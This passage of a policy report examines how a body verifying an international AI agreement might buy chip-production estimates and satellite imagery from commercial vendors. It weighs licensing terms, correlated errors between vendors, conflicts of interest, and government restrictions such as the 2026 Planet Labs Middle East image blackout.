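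If the secretariat alone could read the data, the body could probably use it only as a lead. One compromise would be to let each government's experts examine the figures and assumptions in a supervised room without taking copies, though a state might reasonably want more time than a one-day visit would allow.

The body could also ask for permission to publish figures derived from the data, but a derived figure can reveal the original. Suppose the body announces that a state's packaging plants received enough memory for 1.25 million chips, and the design is publicly known to use eight stacks per chip. Anyone could multiply the two numbers to recover the vendor's estimate of ten million stacks. If the licence allows "derived" figures but forbids disclosure of the underlying data, the body would be unsure whether it could publish the chip figure. It should settle such examples with the vendor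 before signing.

The free data has no such restrictions. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Epoch's figures under a Creative Commons licence, which makes them "free to use, distribute, and reproduce" for anyone who credits the source and authors. A verification body could print them in a public report and give the whole dataset to the accused state. It could also keep its copies permanently, because a publisher cannot withdraw a Creative Commons licence from people who are already using the material. However, Epoch could stop updating the data at any time and has no obligation to answer the body's questions.

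A subscription to SemiAnalysis's accelerator model includes quarterly updates for one year. After that, the workbook can stay on the customer's computer, but access to the dashboard presumably ends, and the contract determines whether the customer may continue using either. Vendors also revise their old figures as they learn more. The body would need the right to keep the exact version it had relied on. Otherwise, a state could later point out that the published evidence no longer matched the vendor's numbers.

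Access to methods varies just as much. Epoch publishes its formulas, price ranges and assumptions, so a government that disputes the result can change one of them and recalculate. *Masters of the Supply Chain*, from the consultancy Creative Strategies, attributes some of its information about TSMC's packaging to unnamed "supply chain checks". It forecasts that TSMC will reach 140,000 packaging wafers a month by the end of 2026, while Epoch's sources give 90,000 to 110,000. The higher figure may be more recent, but an outsider can't question the people who supplied it.

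A research firm may have good reasons to keep its sources' names secret, since the sources could lose their jobs. To learn more about the estimate without finding out who they were, the verification body could ask the firm what kind of person each source was, whether that person saw the figure directly, and whether several sources worked for the same company.

Finally, the vendor may want the right to cancel, for example if another customer objects or if its sources stop talking after an estimate appears in an accusation. The body can't force a firm to keep researching, but it can ask for several months' notice and for deliveries to continue until the end of the year under review. It should also insist that cancellation doesn't affect data it has already received.

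The price would depend on all these rights, so even a published price for an ordinary subscription would be a poor guide to the body's costs. SemiAnalysis advertises *Core Research* partly on the promise that readers will hear about developments before most of the market does. A body checking last year's production doesn't need early news and has little use for forecasts, which gives it one bargaining advantage. It could offer to wait six or twelve months before disclosing anything, by which time the figures would be worth much less to investors. A vendor might then accept broad publication rights at a lower price.

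### Export controls as a trial run

Governments that restrict exports of AI chips face some of the same questions as a verification body. The United States will license exports of the H200 to China only if the exports do not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* points out that its estimates can be used to test this condition. An analyst can calculate how much memory, packaging and wafer capacity the exported chips would need and compare it with world supply. But an estimate of world supply that is 10% too high could hide a shortage that matters a great deal to one company.

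American enforcement depends on the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes BIS as having a fairly small budget and outdated technology as of July 2026. The administration had requested $450 million for the bureau for the next fiscal year, but Avellar thought this would still leave it short of resources.

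Avellar proposes that private companies do more of the work. Exporters would use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for hidden links between a buyer and a restricted company, and would compare the buyer's planned use of the chips with public evidence of its business. These checks are a precedent for using commercial services, but not for estimating a country's production, because they concern individual customers. The exporter, which makes money when the sale goes ahead, would also choose which service to use.

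Independent auditors would have less of a conflict of interest. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit them, although no accreditation system exists yet. If one were set up, the designers of a later AI agreement could learn from it which commercial services found real violations and which mostly produced false alarms. Avellar, too, expects that methods developed for export controls could help verify such an agreement.

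### Subscription, commissioned study or panel

The simplest way to buy data is to subscribe to an existing product. The vendor spreads the cost of its research over many customers and does not learn which country the body suspects. It also cannot easily adjust the figures to please the body, because investors who use the same figures would notice. But the product is designed for investors, so it may have excellent figures for Nvidia's revenue and nothing on how many chips a particular state packaged.

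The body can commission a study of exactly what it needs to know, such as TSMC's output by country or the capacity of a new Chinese packaging plant. It can also require ownership of the results, which removes most of the problems with publication. But it has to pay the whole cost, and ordering the study reveals what it is interested in. It could hide its suspicions by commissioning the same study for five countries when only one worried it, at perhaps several times the price. A study also goes out of date quickly in an industry where packaging capacity can almost double in a year.

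The body could instead follow OPEC and appoint a standing panel of vendors, asking each for the same figure every quarter and using the agreement's own definition of a finished chip. The members would see a continuous record, and no single firm could end the arrangement by leaving. The body might also be able to publish an average without revealing each firm's estimate, though this needs at least three firms. With two, a firm that had estimated 9 million memory stacks and saw an average of 10 million would know that its rival had estimated 11 million.

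Suitable firms for a panel may be hard to find in sufficient number. Epoch's component estimates depend on Counterpoint's market shares and TrendForce's capacity figures, so a panel of those three would have much less independent information than a panel of three unrelated firms. Before appointing any firms, the body would need to ask them where their numbers came from, and some might decline to answer.

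A new body would probably do best to start with the free data and one or two subscriptions, which it could buy before its members had agreed on a method. It could compare these figures with the first declarations to see where the figures were too coarse to be useful. It could then commission studies to fill those gaps, which would most likely be in Chinese production and in the split of companies' output by country. It could appoint a panel of vendors later, once its members had agreed on what counts as a chip and it knew which vendors were worth including.

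## Errors and interests of data vendors

A verification body that buys estimates from several vendors will probably average them. Averaging works well against random error, such as a contact misremembering a figure, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. It works less well against bias, one vendor's tendency to err in the same direction every time. A vendor that assumes every packaging line runs at full capacity will keep overestimating output, and averaging will shrink that error but not remove it. Averaging helps least against correlated error, when several vendors err in the same direction because they share a source or an assumption.

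### Counting Huawei's chips

Estimates of how many Ascend AI processors Huawei would make in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional subcommittee that China could make at most 200,000, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, estimated 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Yet *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. It may have missed SemiAnalysis's figure or counted chips differently.

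Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output measured different things. Huawei's 910C processor contains two dies and its less advanced 910B contains one, so a million dies could make anywhere from half a million to a million chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites unnamed people who expected up to a million dies in 2025. They said Huawei was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs and had reserved about 100,000 more, mainly for its own cloud business. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan expected 600,000 to 650,000 dies from Chinese plants alone. Huawei also had a large stock made by TSMC. After the year ended, the research firm IDC estimated that Huawei had shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters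 story in Khaleej Times.

| Source of the 2025 figure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | At most 200,000 | Ascend chips China could make |
| Gulf News | About 300,000 | 910C chips for sale or reserved |
| Gulf News | Up to 1,000,000 | Dies |
| JP Morgan | 600,000–650,000 | Dies from Chinese plants |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascend chips, including 653,000 910Cs |
| IDC | About 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped in China |

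The estimates still disagree when everything is converted to dies. If all of SemiAnalysis's chips other than 910Cs had one die each, making them all would take about 1.46 million dies, 46% more than the upper limit in Gulf News. Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That would take nearly 2.5 million dies, about four times JP Morgan's estimate for all Chinese plants. But they write in the same article that Huawei would have made only 1.175 million chips if memory had not been scarce. A delay between making the dies and packaging them might explain the difference. A verification body should ask SemiAnalysis about this before relying on any of these numbers.

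IDC's figure is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's, and this agreement supports both figures if IDC reached its own independently. But SemiAnalysis had published its estimate about seven months before the Reuters story, which doesn't describe IDC's method, so IDC could have relied on that estimate. If China had declared 300,000 Ascend chips for 2025, the verification body might have judged the declaration to be plausible or to be well under half the true number, depending on which vendor it had hired.

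### Customers, sources and opinions

Chip research firms commonly sell to investors and to companies in the industry they measure. A firm that publishes an unflattering estimate of a company may lose that company's subscription and the help of employees there who contributed to earlier estimates. Investors put little pressure on the firm to be accurate about a state-owned fab whose shares they can't buy, and few would cancel over a 20% error.

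A firm's sources may have their own interests too. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, describes this problem in its *Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies* (2012). Agencies such as Platts and Argus assess oil prices partly from trades that companies report voluntarily, and a company may report only the trades that suit it. IOSCO cites cases in which traders made false reports to profit from contracts tied to the published price. Similarly, a chip supplier could tell an analyst about a large order and not mention that the customer later cancelled it. A state that knew a verification body used a particular firm's estimates would have a reason to feed that firm false information.

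Vendors also have opinions about policy. Patel and colleagues argue in the same article that enforcing export controls on China is "absolutely critical". The Council on Foreign Relations also wants to keep the controls, but it uses low estimates of Huawei's output to argue that they work. SemiAnalysis combines a high estimate with a warning about what Huawei could do if the controls were loosened. Kessler's agency enforces the controls, so a low number reflects well on it. Readers therefore can't tell which way an estimate is biased just from what its author wants. To find out, a verification body would need to compare a vendor's past estimates with what factories turned out to have made.

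### Borrowed numbers

Vendors often get their numbers from one another. OPEC's secondary sources, whose production estimates it averaged, consulted one another before publishing. They could also see many of the other estimates afterwards, which sometimes led them to revise their own. Mollet and Al Muhanna call the result "something of an echo chamber". BP's widely used annual review of energy statistics took its production figures from OPEC's average, and academic papers cited such figures as if they were measurements. Comparing Platts's estimate with BP's would have been only a partly independent check, because Platts's estimate was included in the average that BP used.

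Estimates of chip production and sales that seem independent can also share sources. Epoch AI says that its annual estimates of chip components agree with several independent ones, including those of TrendForce and SemiWiki. But Epoch also uses both as sources for packaging capacity, so their agreement on packaging is weaker evidence than agreement with JP Morgan might be. For Huawei's sales, Epoch combines other analysts' estimates. A body that bought SemiAnalysis's figure and checked it against Epoch's free one might therefore be using the same estimate twice.

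Much of the uncertainty about Huawei's AI chip output comes from the number of dies it obtained from TSMC. The think tank CSIS, citing government sources, put this at more than 2 million, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. That would be enough for a million 910Cs, of which about 75% would survive packaging, leaving 750,000. SemiAnalysis puts the stock at more than 2.9 million dies, which by the same calculation would give almost 1.1 million chips. A firm that borrows a wrong die count will get a wrong estimate even if the rest of its model is sound.

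An estimate can also depend on the official figure it is meant to test. Energy Intelligence generally accepted Saudi Arabia's own output figures for earlier months and used them as a benchmark for new estimates. If a country under-reported its output by 10% every month, an estimate made this way would tend to be 10% too low as well, and would appear to confirm the false figure.

Epoch AI discloses a milder example. It estimates how many chips Nvidia sold by dividing revenue by a price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) outside China up to October 2025. Epoch raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 partly because of that statement, and its model then gave an estimate of 4.3 million. A higher price means fewer chips for the same revenue, so the adjustment brought the estimate closer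 to Huang's figure, which Epoch compared it with.

Blackwell, the next generation, is a better test, because Epoch mentions no such adjustment to its prices. The model gave 2.54 million chips, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia had disclosed. Huang said 6 million, but he was counting the two dies in each chip separately. Since the model was too high for Hopper and too low for Blackwell, its total for the two generations is only 2% below Nvidia's, which makes the model look much more accurate than it is.

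Vendors may also change their figures without explaining why. In December 2025 the brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market that year at about 54%, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse*, which also reports a Bernstein forecast, gives roughly 40% for the same year. Bernstein may have revised its estimate, or one figure may measure chips and the other revenue. In a market of 4 million cards, IDC's estimate for 2025, a difference of 14 percentage points would be 560,000 cards. A verification body would have to explain a difference of that size in a case against a state.

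### How much several vendors are worth

Suppose that *n* firms estimate the same output, that each firm's error has a standard deviation of *s*, and that the errors of any two firms have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one firm's error is no guide to another's. If it is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the sum of the estimates is then *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². Dividing by *n*² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of their average:

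standard deviation of the mean = s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

If five firms' estimates each have a standard error *s* of 15%, the standard error of their average is 6.7% if their errors are independent and 12.4% if the correlation between them is 0.6. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has published the correlation between chip research firms' errors.

| Number of firms | r = 0 | r = 0.6 |
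|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 11.8% |

If the firms' errors have a correlation of 0.6, hiring more firms soon helps little, and no number of them can bring the combined error below 11.6%. Five such firms reduce the error about as much as one and a half independent ones would. The body would do better with two independent firms than with 20 that share sources.

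Suppose a state declares an output of 1.00 million chips and five vendors' estimates average 1.20 million. If the declaration is true, the vendors' average is 200,000 too high. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is about 67,000 chips, so the gap is 3.0 standard deviations. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation is about 124,000 chips and the gap is only 1.6 standard deviations.

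If the errors are normally distributed, an honest state would face a gap at least this large in about 1 in 700 cases when the vendors' errors are independent, but in about 1 in 19 when they are correlated. With correlated errors, a body that checked 20 honest declarations a year would expect about one false alarm. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a polite question, but not if it leads to an accusation.

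The body could easily miss the problem, because correlated errors also make the vendors look more precise. If it didn't know *s*, it might estimate *s* from the spread of the vendors' figures. With a correlation of 0.6, that spread would typically be about 9.5% instead of 15%. If the body also assumed the errors were independent, it would put the standard deviation of the vendors' average at 4.2% and think the gap was 4.7 standard deviations, when it was really 1.6.

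The formula also assumes that the vendors are right on average. If they all overestimated output by 20%, perhaps because they used the same inflated figure for packaging capacity, their average estimate for an honest state that declared 1.00 million chips would be about 1.20 million every year. The estimates might agree closely, and nothing in them would reveal the bias.

### Testing the vendors

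The IAEA's comparison exercises for laboratories are a useful model for testing vendors. They cover the main techniques for analysing safeguards samples and include laboratories both inside and outside the IAEA's network. The laboratories usually measure portions of the same material, so the organiser can see whose results differ from the rest. If the organiser knows what the material contains, it can also detect an error that all the laboratories share. Member states supply the IAEA with reference materials.

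For chip estimates, the equivalent of a reference material is a factory where inspectors have counted the output. A verification body could ask each vendor for a sealed estimate of the factory's production last quarter and open the estimates only after the inspectors had finished counting. If a vendor's estimates were consistently about 10% too high, the body could correct for it. The errors would also provide values for *s* and *r* and reveal any bias common to all the vendors.

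These tests would take a long time to estimate the correlation reliably. After eight quarters, an observed correlation of 0.6 between two firms would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. Combining results for several pairs of firms would help, but the body would probably still need years of data.

The test factories would also be easier to estimate than the ones the body worries about most. A vendor might be 5% off at a TSMC plant, where it has published revenue and many contacts, and 50% off at a secret military fab. If vendors knew which plants were in the test, they could also put extra effort into those or persuade the owner to tell them the answer.

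Some errors are detectable without a factory count. Epoch AI estimates how many components its estimated number of chips would have needed and compares that with its estimate of world supply. For 2025, it estimated about a 5% chance that the chips needed more memory than was available, and approximately zero chance for packaging. This check can catch large overestimates but not underestimates, and the supply figure may itself be wrong.

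Publishing methods makes other mistakes easier to find. Outsiders only know that Epoch adjusted its Hopper prices because Epoch disclosed it, and a firm with a private model could make the same adjustment without anyone noticing. But disclosure also makes it easier for a state to deceive a vendor, because the state can learn which indicators the vendor uses and falsify them.

### The oil-price principles

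A body that wanted rules for its vendors could start from the IOSCO principles. IOSCO wrote them at the request of the G20 governments, in collaboration with OPEC, the IEA and the International Energy Forum. Under the principles, a price agency should publish its methods, including when its staff may use judgment or leave out data. Before making an important change to its methods, it should give notice and let users comment. It should have a procedure for periods when one company supplies a large share of the data. It should keep records of the data and its staff's judgments for at least five years, and an outside auditor should review its work every year.

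Under the rules on conflicts of interest, agencies should keep their price assessments separate from any other business that might influence them. Managers and staff must not make trades of their own that contribute to an assessment, and the agency must disclose any conflict arising from its ownership. A verification body would need a similar ownership rule for its panel, since two of OPEC's seven sources at one point had the same parent company.

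These rules would deal with some of the problems in chip estimates. Bernstein's readers would know whether it had revised Nvidia's share, and a firm that relied on one leaked die count would have to say so. But the auditor checks whether an agency has followed its own method and the principles, and a firm can follow a method that gives the wrong answer.

The principles are also voluntary. IOSCO feared that strict regulation might lead oil companies to stop supplying data, so it relied on commercial pressure instead. It recommended that financial regulators consider banning trade in contracts tied to the prices of agencies that did not comply. In *Oil price reporting agencies' principles won't deter manipulation, say critics*, Liz Bossley, the head of an energy consultancy, argued that the agencies were too important to leave unregulated. Barrington reported for Reuters that IOSCO later decided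 the agencies were following the principles and no longer needed annual reviews. This suggests that data firms will accept such rules when they have business to lose, though it doesn't show that their prices became more accurate.

The principles cover the oil prices that Platts and Argus publish but not their estimates of OPEC's production, as Mollet and Al Muhanna point out. The principles don't cover chip estimates either, so a verification body would have to write similar terms into its contracts. It would have less commercial power over vendors than financial regulators have over price agencies, and a firm with hundreds of investors as customers might refuse the terms.

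Customer disclosure would probably be the hardest term to negotiate, because firms keep their client lists confidential. As a compromise, an auditor could inspect the list and tell the body only whether any chipmaker, or any company owned by a state under review, provided more than, say, 10% of the firm's revenue.

If the verification body excluded every firm with a conflict of interest, it might have none left. It could instead look for firms with different customers and sources, preferably from different countries. A Chinese and an American research firm would each have biases, but they would be less likely to share them, and the body could learn from their disagreements. Each firm's government could also pressure it.

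## Governments' power over the companies that sell the data

### The 2026 blackout

Planet Labs, an American company, sells satellite images to governments, newsrooms, insurers and commodity traders. On 6 March 2026, six days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it began holding back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. The following week it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases (Al-Monitor, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, because the US government had asked all image providers to do so. The hold covered images going back to 9 March (Shakil, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters, 2026). Planet would make exceptions case by case, for urgent needs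 or in the public interest.

Planet's account of the government's role changed over those weeks. In March a spokesperson said no government had required the longer delay and called it "Planet's decision", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April the company cited a government request but said it would comply "voluntarily", according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*.

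Vantor, the other large American supplier, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing policy. During a conflict, the policy lets Vantor limit who can order new images or buy old ones of places where American or allied forces are operating, or that adversaries are attacking. Vantor's account seems to conflict with Planet's statement that the request went to all providers. Perhaps officials saw no need to ask a company that had already restricted access.

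The stated reason for the restrictions was that Iran might use the images to aim its missiles. This fear was reasonable. A Chinese company, MizarVision, published annotated images of American aircraft at a Saudi air base shortly before Iran struck it on 27 March, wounding at least 12 Americans, according to Fox News' *Satellite images may have tipped off Iran before US base attack*. But John Moolenaar, the congressman who raised the matter, thought the images probably came from Airbus, a European company. *Blind Spots* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports no evidence that Iran used images from any American vendor.

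Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told the Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay already solved the targeting problem. He guessed the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment. Early in the war, satellite images had helped reporters conclude that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in Minab, killing about 175 people.

How much a delay would harm a verification body's work depends on what it is checking. A two-week delay would barely affect a check of a year's declared chip production, but it could cause the body to miss lorries removing uranium from a tunnel. An indefinite hold would be a problem in both cases.

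Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* describes the 14-day delay as a limit on commercial access, which suggests that authorised government users kept theirs. The IAEA, as an international organisation, does not clearly belong to either group, and neither CJR nor Shakil reports whether the restrictions affected it. The agency saw damage from the 27 March attack on Iran's Khondab plant in an image within two days, while Planet's commercial customers were waiting 14, so it must have had faster access to Planet's images or another source. This does not show what access it had after 4 April.

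It is also unclear how fully access has returned. The trade publication SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July that Planet had restored its Middle East images after nearly four months. But a New York Times video from November, summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), described restrictions across the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) also described limits on images of Gaza and southern Lebanon at the end of that month. Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September, so Planet was releasing at least some pictures of the Gulf by the autumn. Planet may have restored access generally, or it may have been making the case-by-case releases it promised in April.

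### How a government can stop a sale

Since 1992 every American company that operates imaging satellites has needed a licence from NOAA, the government's ocean and weather agency. The licence lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. But companies have good reason to agree when the government asks them to withhold images, because they know it could order them to. AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) reports that licensed companies set up their own restriction procedures to avoid penalties.

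A request also gives the government more freedom than an order. Under the American rules, as revised in 2020, restrictions are to cover the "smallest area" and last "for the shortest period necessary". Planet's hold covered several countries and had no fixed end date. Because the company had agreed to it voluntarily, customers had no formal order to compare with those limits.

Governments also have power over these companies as customers. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. It could hardly do this today, when many companies in several countries operate such satellites, but it is now a much more important customer. MigNews' *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that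 American defence and intelligence agencies provide as much as 59% of some operators' revenue. The same article mentions gaps in images of places well outside the Iran war zone, including Crete, South Sudan and an air base in California.

This dependence may soon have a firmer legal basis. Abdel-Ghani reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

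A government can also let a company sell its images but limit their detail. A 1996 law, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. For years the limit was two metres. In 2020 American regulators lowered it to 40 centimetres because foreign companies were already selling sharper images. A verification body might not notice such a limit at first, because it would still receive an image.

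Foreign companies are harder to control, but sanctions can affect some of them. On 8 May 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Chang Guang, which runs China's largest commercial imaging network, and three other entities. It accused them of supplying images that helped Iran attack American forces, according to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. China's foreign ministry called reports of such a link untrue. A sanctioned company's satellites still work, but banks may refuse to handle payments to it, so a verification body could have trouble paying for images it is legally free to buy. Export controls can apply earlier, since a satellite built abroad with American parts may need an American licence.

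### Ukraine and Copernicus

In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial satellite images that the American government had bought, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid. Ukraine received the images through an American government platform, so Washington could cut it off without using any of its powers over the companies that sold them. A verification body that relied on images donated by a member state would face the same risk. It would be safer buying the same images under its own contract.

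In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, CJR reports. It had good reason to do so, because Russia could use the images to choose targets. But a state under inspection could seek a similar agreement for worse reasons, so a verification body should ask its vendors whether they have signed any.

Governments can also restrict free public data. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, gives away images from its Sentinel satellites. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) describes how newsrooms turned to Copernicus when American commercial images became scarce. On 13 July 2026 the EU decided to delay images of part of the Sea of Oman by 24 hours, at the request of the United States. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* dates the request to 26 May.

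The delay is mild, and the EU published its decision, so users at least know that the measure exists and who asked for it. But the EU has not published the boundary of the area or an end date, and the European Commission has said only that the measure will last as long as necessary. The case also shows that an American request can succeed with a supplier that is outside American jurisdiction and has no sales to lose.

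### Which of these powers would reach chip data

A company does not need an operating licence to publish market research in the United States. According to CJR, shutter control is largely safe from challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because it applies to satellite operators and not to news publishers. An order forbidding SemiAnalysis to publish an estimate of memory production would look much more like censorship of a publisher, and a court would probably be less willing to allow it. The government is also a less important customer for chip research firms than for satellite operators.

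A government can more easily cut off the firms' sources. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided offices of Capvision, a consultancy that put clients in touch with industry experts, as part of a campaign they justified on national security grounds. After that, an engineer at a Chinese fab would have good reason to refuse a call from a foreign analyst. The firms might still publish estimates every quarter, but with more guesswork.

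Epoch AI's wafer estimates start from the revenue that TSMC reports for each production process. If TSMC combined its advanced processes into one figure, perhaps at the suggestion of Taiwan's government, Epoch could no longer make the calculation in the same way, even though nobody had censored or contacted it.

Governments have even more power over customs data, because they create it. In 2022 India made it a crime to publish the details of individual importers' and exporters' shipments from customs forms, unless another law requires publication. In the United States, companies can ask the customs service to keep their names out of the ship manifests it releases. A state under inspection can therefore close its own records, and the verification body would have to rely on records of the same goods from that state's trading partners.

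Where the vendors are based affects which states they can cover well. SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI and ImportGenius are American, TrendForce is Taiwanese, TechInsights and Descartes are Canadian, and Yole is French. The United States would probably not object if these firms helped a verification body question China's declaration, but China could make it hard for them to learn anything. If the body questioned an American or Taiwanese declaration, the firms would have better sources, but their own governments or close allies might want them to keep quiet, and the body could lose their data when it needed it most.

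Selective release can also make accurate data misleading. Early in the Iran war, Vantor gave the media some high-resolution images of the region, mostly showing damage to Iranian sites. The images were presumably genuine, but someone who had only those would have underestimated the damage to American bases, which reporters later pieced together from other sources. Similarly, a verification body that received precise figures on one country's chip production and vague ones on another's might find discrepancies only in the first.

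### What an order reveals

Even a vendor that fills every order learns from those orders which places interest the verification body, when its interest began, and how much it is willing to pay for speed. Airbus lets subscribers draw an area on a map and emails them whenever a new image of it enters the archive. If a verification body used this service, its full set of alerts would be close to a list of the places it worries about.

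The vendor's employees might leak information about an investigation, or its government might demand it. A government that learned of an investigation into an ally could warn the ally, which might then clear out a building before inspectors arrived. If the investigation concerned a rival, the government might leak the suspicion to the press before the verification body had checked it. The body might never find out how the ally or the press had learned of the investigation.

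Restrictions make it harder for a verification body to keep its suspicions secret. Under Planet's case-by-case system, a customer who wants a withheld picture has to show that the need is urgent or that release is in the public interest. A verification body would struggle to do this without explaining what it suspected. If the company then consulted officials about the risk of releasing the picture, it could pass that explanation on to them.

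The verification body can hide which site it suspects by ordering images of ordinary sites too. CJR reports that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image. At an assumed $300 each, images of the suspicious site and 49 others would cost $15,000, or $180,000 a year if ordered monthly, which a well-funded body could afford. But ordering a second, sharper image of only the suspicious site would reveal it, so follow-up orders need decoys too.

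Bulk subscriptions are a cheaper way to hide the target. The body could get Planet's regular images of an entire country without saying which valley mattered. It would have to download them all, since streaming only a few would reveal the target. It could also get a market research firm's whole workbook and avoid asking about one plant, although such questions might be the most useful part of the service.

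### Other suppliers and stored archives

A bulk subscription hides which sites a verification body is watching, but the body still depends on the vendor to keep delivering. During the 2026 blackout, reporters bought pictures from Airbus and from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. A verification body could sign contracts with several such suppliers in advance. It would need to check which satellites each reseller used, since several resellers might depend on the same operator.

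All of these suppliers are in countries friendly to the United States. Moolenaar urged the Pentagon to press Airbus to restrict its images, and Airbus would not tell CJR its policy for the region. A Chinese supplier would be much less likely to give in to American pressure. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) cites Kevin O'Connell, whom it describes as head of the US Office of Space Commerce, warning that China could easily supply images of the same areas. But a Chinese company might refuse to sell images of a Chinese military fab, so the body would need suppliers in China as well as in US-friendly countries.

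Accused states will distrust some of those suppliers, but this is less of a problem if the verification body can check their images. The Washington Post checked satellite images published by Iran, which had an interest in exaggerating, when it assessed the damage Iran had done to American bases. Reporters compared them with older, high-resolution images from Planet and recent, lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, and found that the Iranian images appeared genuine. In all, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. A verification body could likewise use a low-resolution image from a trusted source to check a sharper one from a distrusted supplier.

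The Post could make the comparison partly because it still had access to older Planet images. A verification body should not assume it will keep such access. On 6 March a researcher found that pictures of Iran's coast he had viewed a day earlier were no longer available, according to Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*, which cites The Economist. A body that had saved the pictures on its own computers would still have had them, if its licence let it keep them.

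Archives can't show anything that happens after the supply stops, so the contract should require the vendor to keep taking pictures during a suspension and hand them over afterwards. SatNews reports that when Planet restored access, researchers could study what had happened during the blackout. A four-month gap might only delay the conclusion about an annual declaration of chip production, but it would be much more serious for material that a state could move in a night.

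### A promise not to obstruct sales

The members of an AI agreement could also promise not to stop companies from selling data to the verification body, a commercial version of the Cold War non-interference clauses. The promise would have to cover informal requests as well as orders. Otherwise a state could make an informal request, as the United States did in 2026, without breaking the promise.

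States at war would reasonably insist on an exception. It could allow a short delay for a defined area, with a published end date that the state could extend only by giving new reasons. The agreement could also require each state to tell the body about any request it made to a vendor, and each vendor's contract could require the vendor to report such requests too. A state that broke the promise would still get its blackout, but the body could report the breach, and the agreement could give inspectors a right to visit the places concerned.

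A more modest version would have governments treat the body as an authorised government user when they restrict commercial sales. This would probably be easier to negotiate, because the body could promise not to publish sensitive images until the danger had passed. But it would work only while governments respected that status, and Ukraine's experience in 2025 suggests that such access can end quickly over an unrelated dispute.

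None of this binds a state that has not joined the agreement. A promise not to obstruct sales also does little to protect market research, because a government can frighten the engineers who talk to analysts without breaking that promise.

### Satellites of its own

A verification body could avoid most of the problems with image vendors by owning satellites. At the UN General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to help verify arms control agreements and monitor crises. A UN group of experts reported in 1981 that the idea was technically feasible. The agency would have first analysed images supplied by states, then built ground stations to receive data directly from states' satellites, and finally launched its own satellites.

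The United States and the Soviet Union opposed the proposal, and it went no further. They were the only countries with advanced monitoring satellites, so they had the most to lose if other countries could get similar images. In its first two stages, the agency would also have depended on their satellites for most of its useful images. Launching its own satellites from the start would have avoided this but cost far more, and the other members were not willing to pay for it over the superpowers' objections. There was also no agreement on who would choose the targets or interpret disputed images.

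Part of the French plan has since come about in other ways. Western European governments set up a joint satellite centre in Spain in the early 1990s, which now belongs to the EU. The IAEA's imagery unit, which dates from 2001, does much of what France wanted from the first stage, but it can buy pictures rather than wait for the superpowers to provide them.

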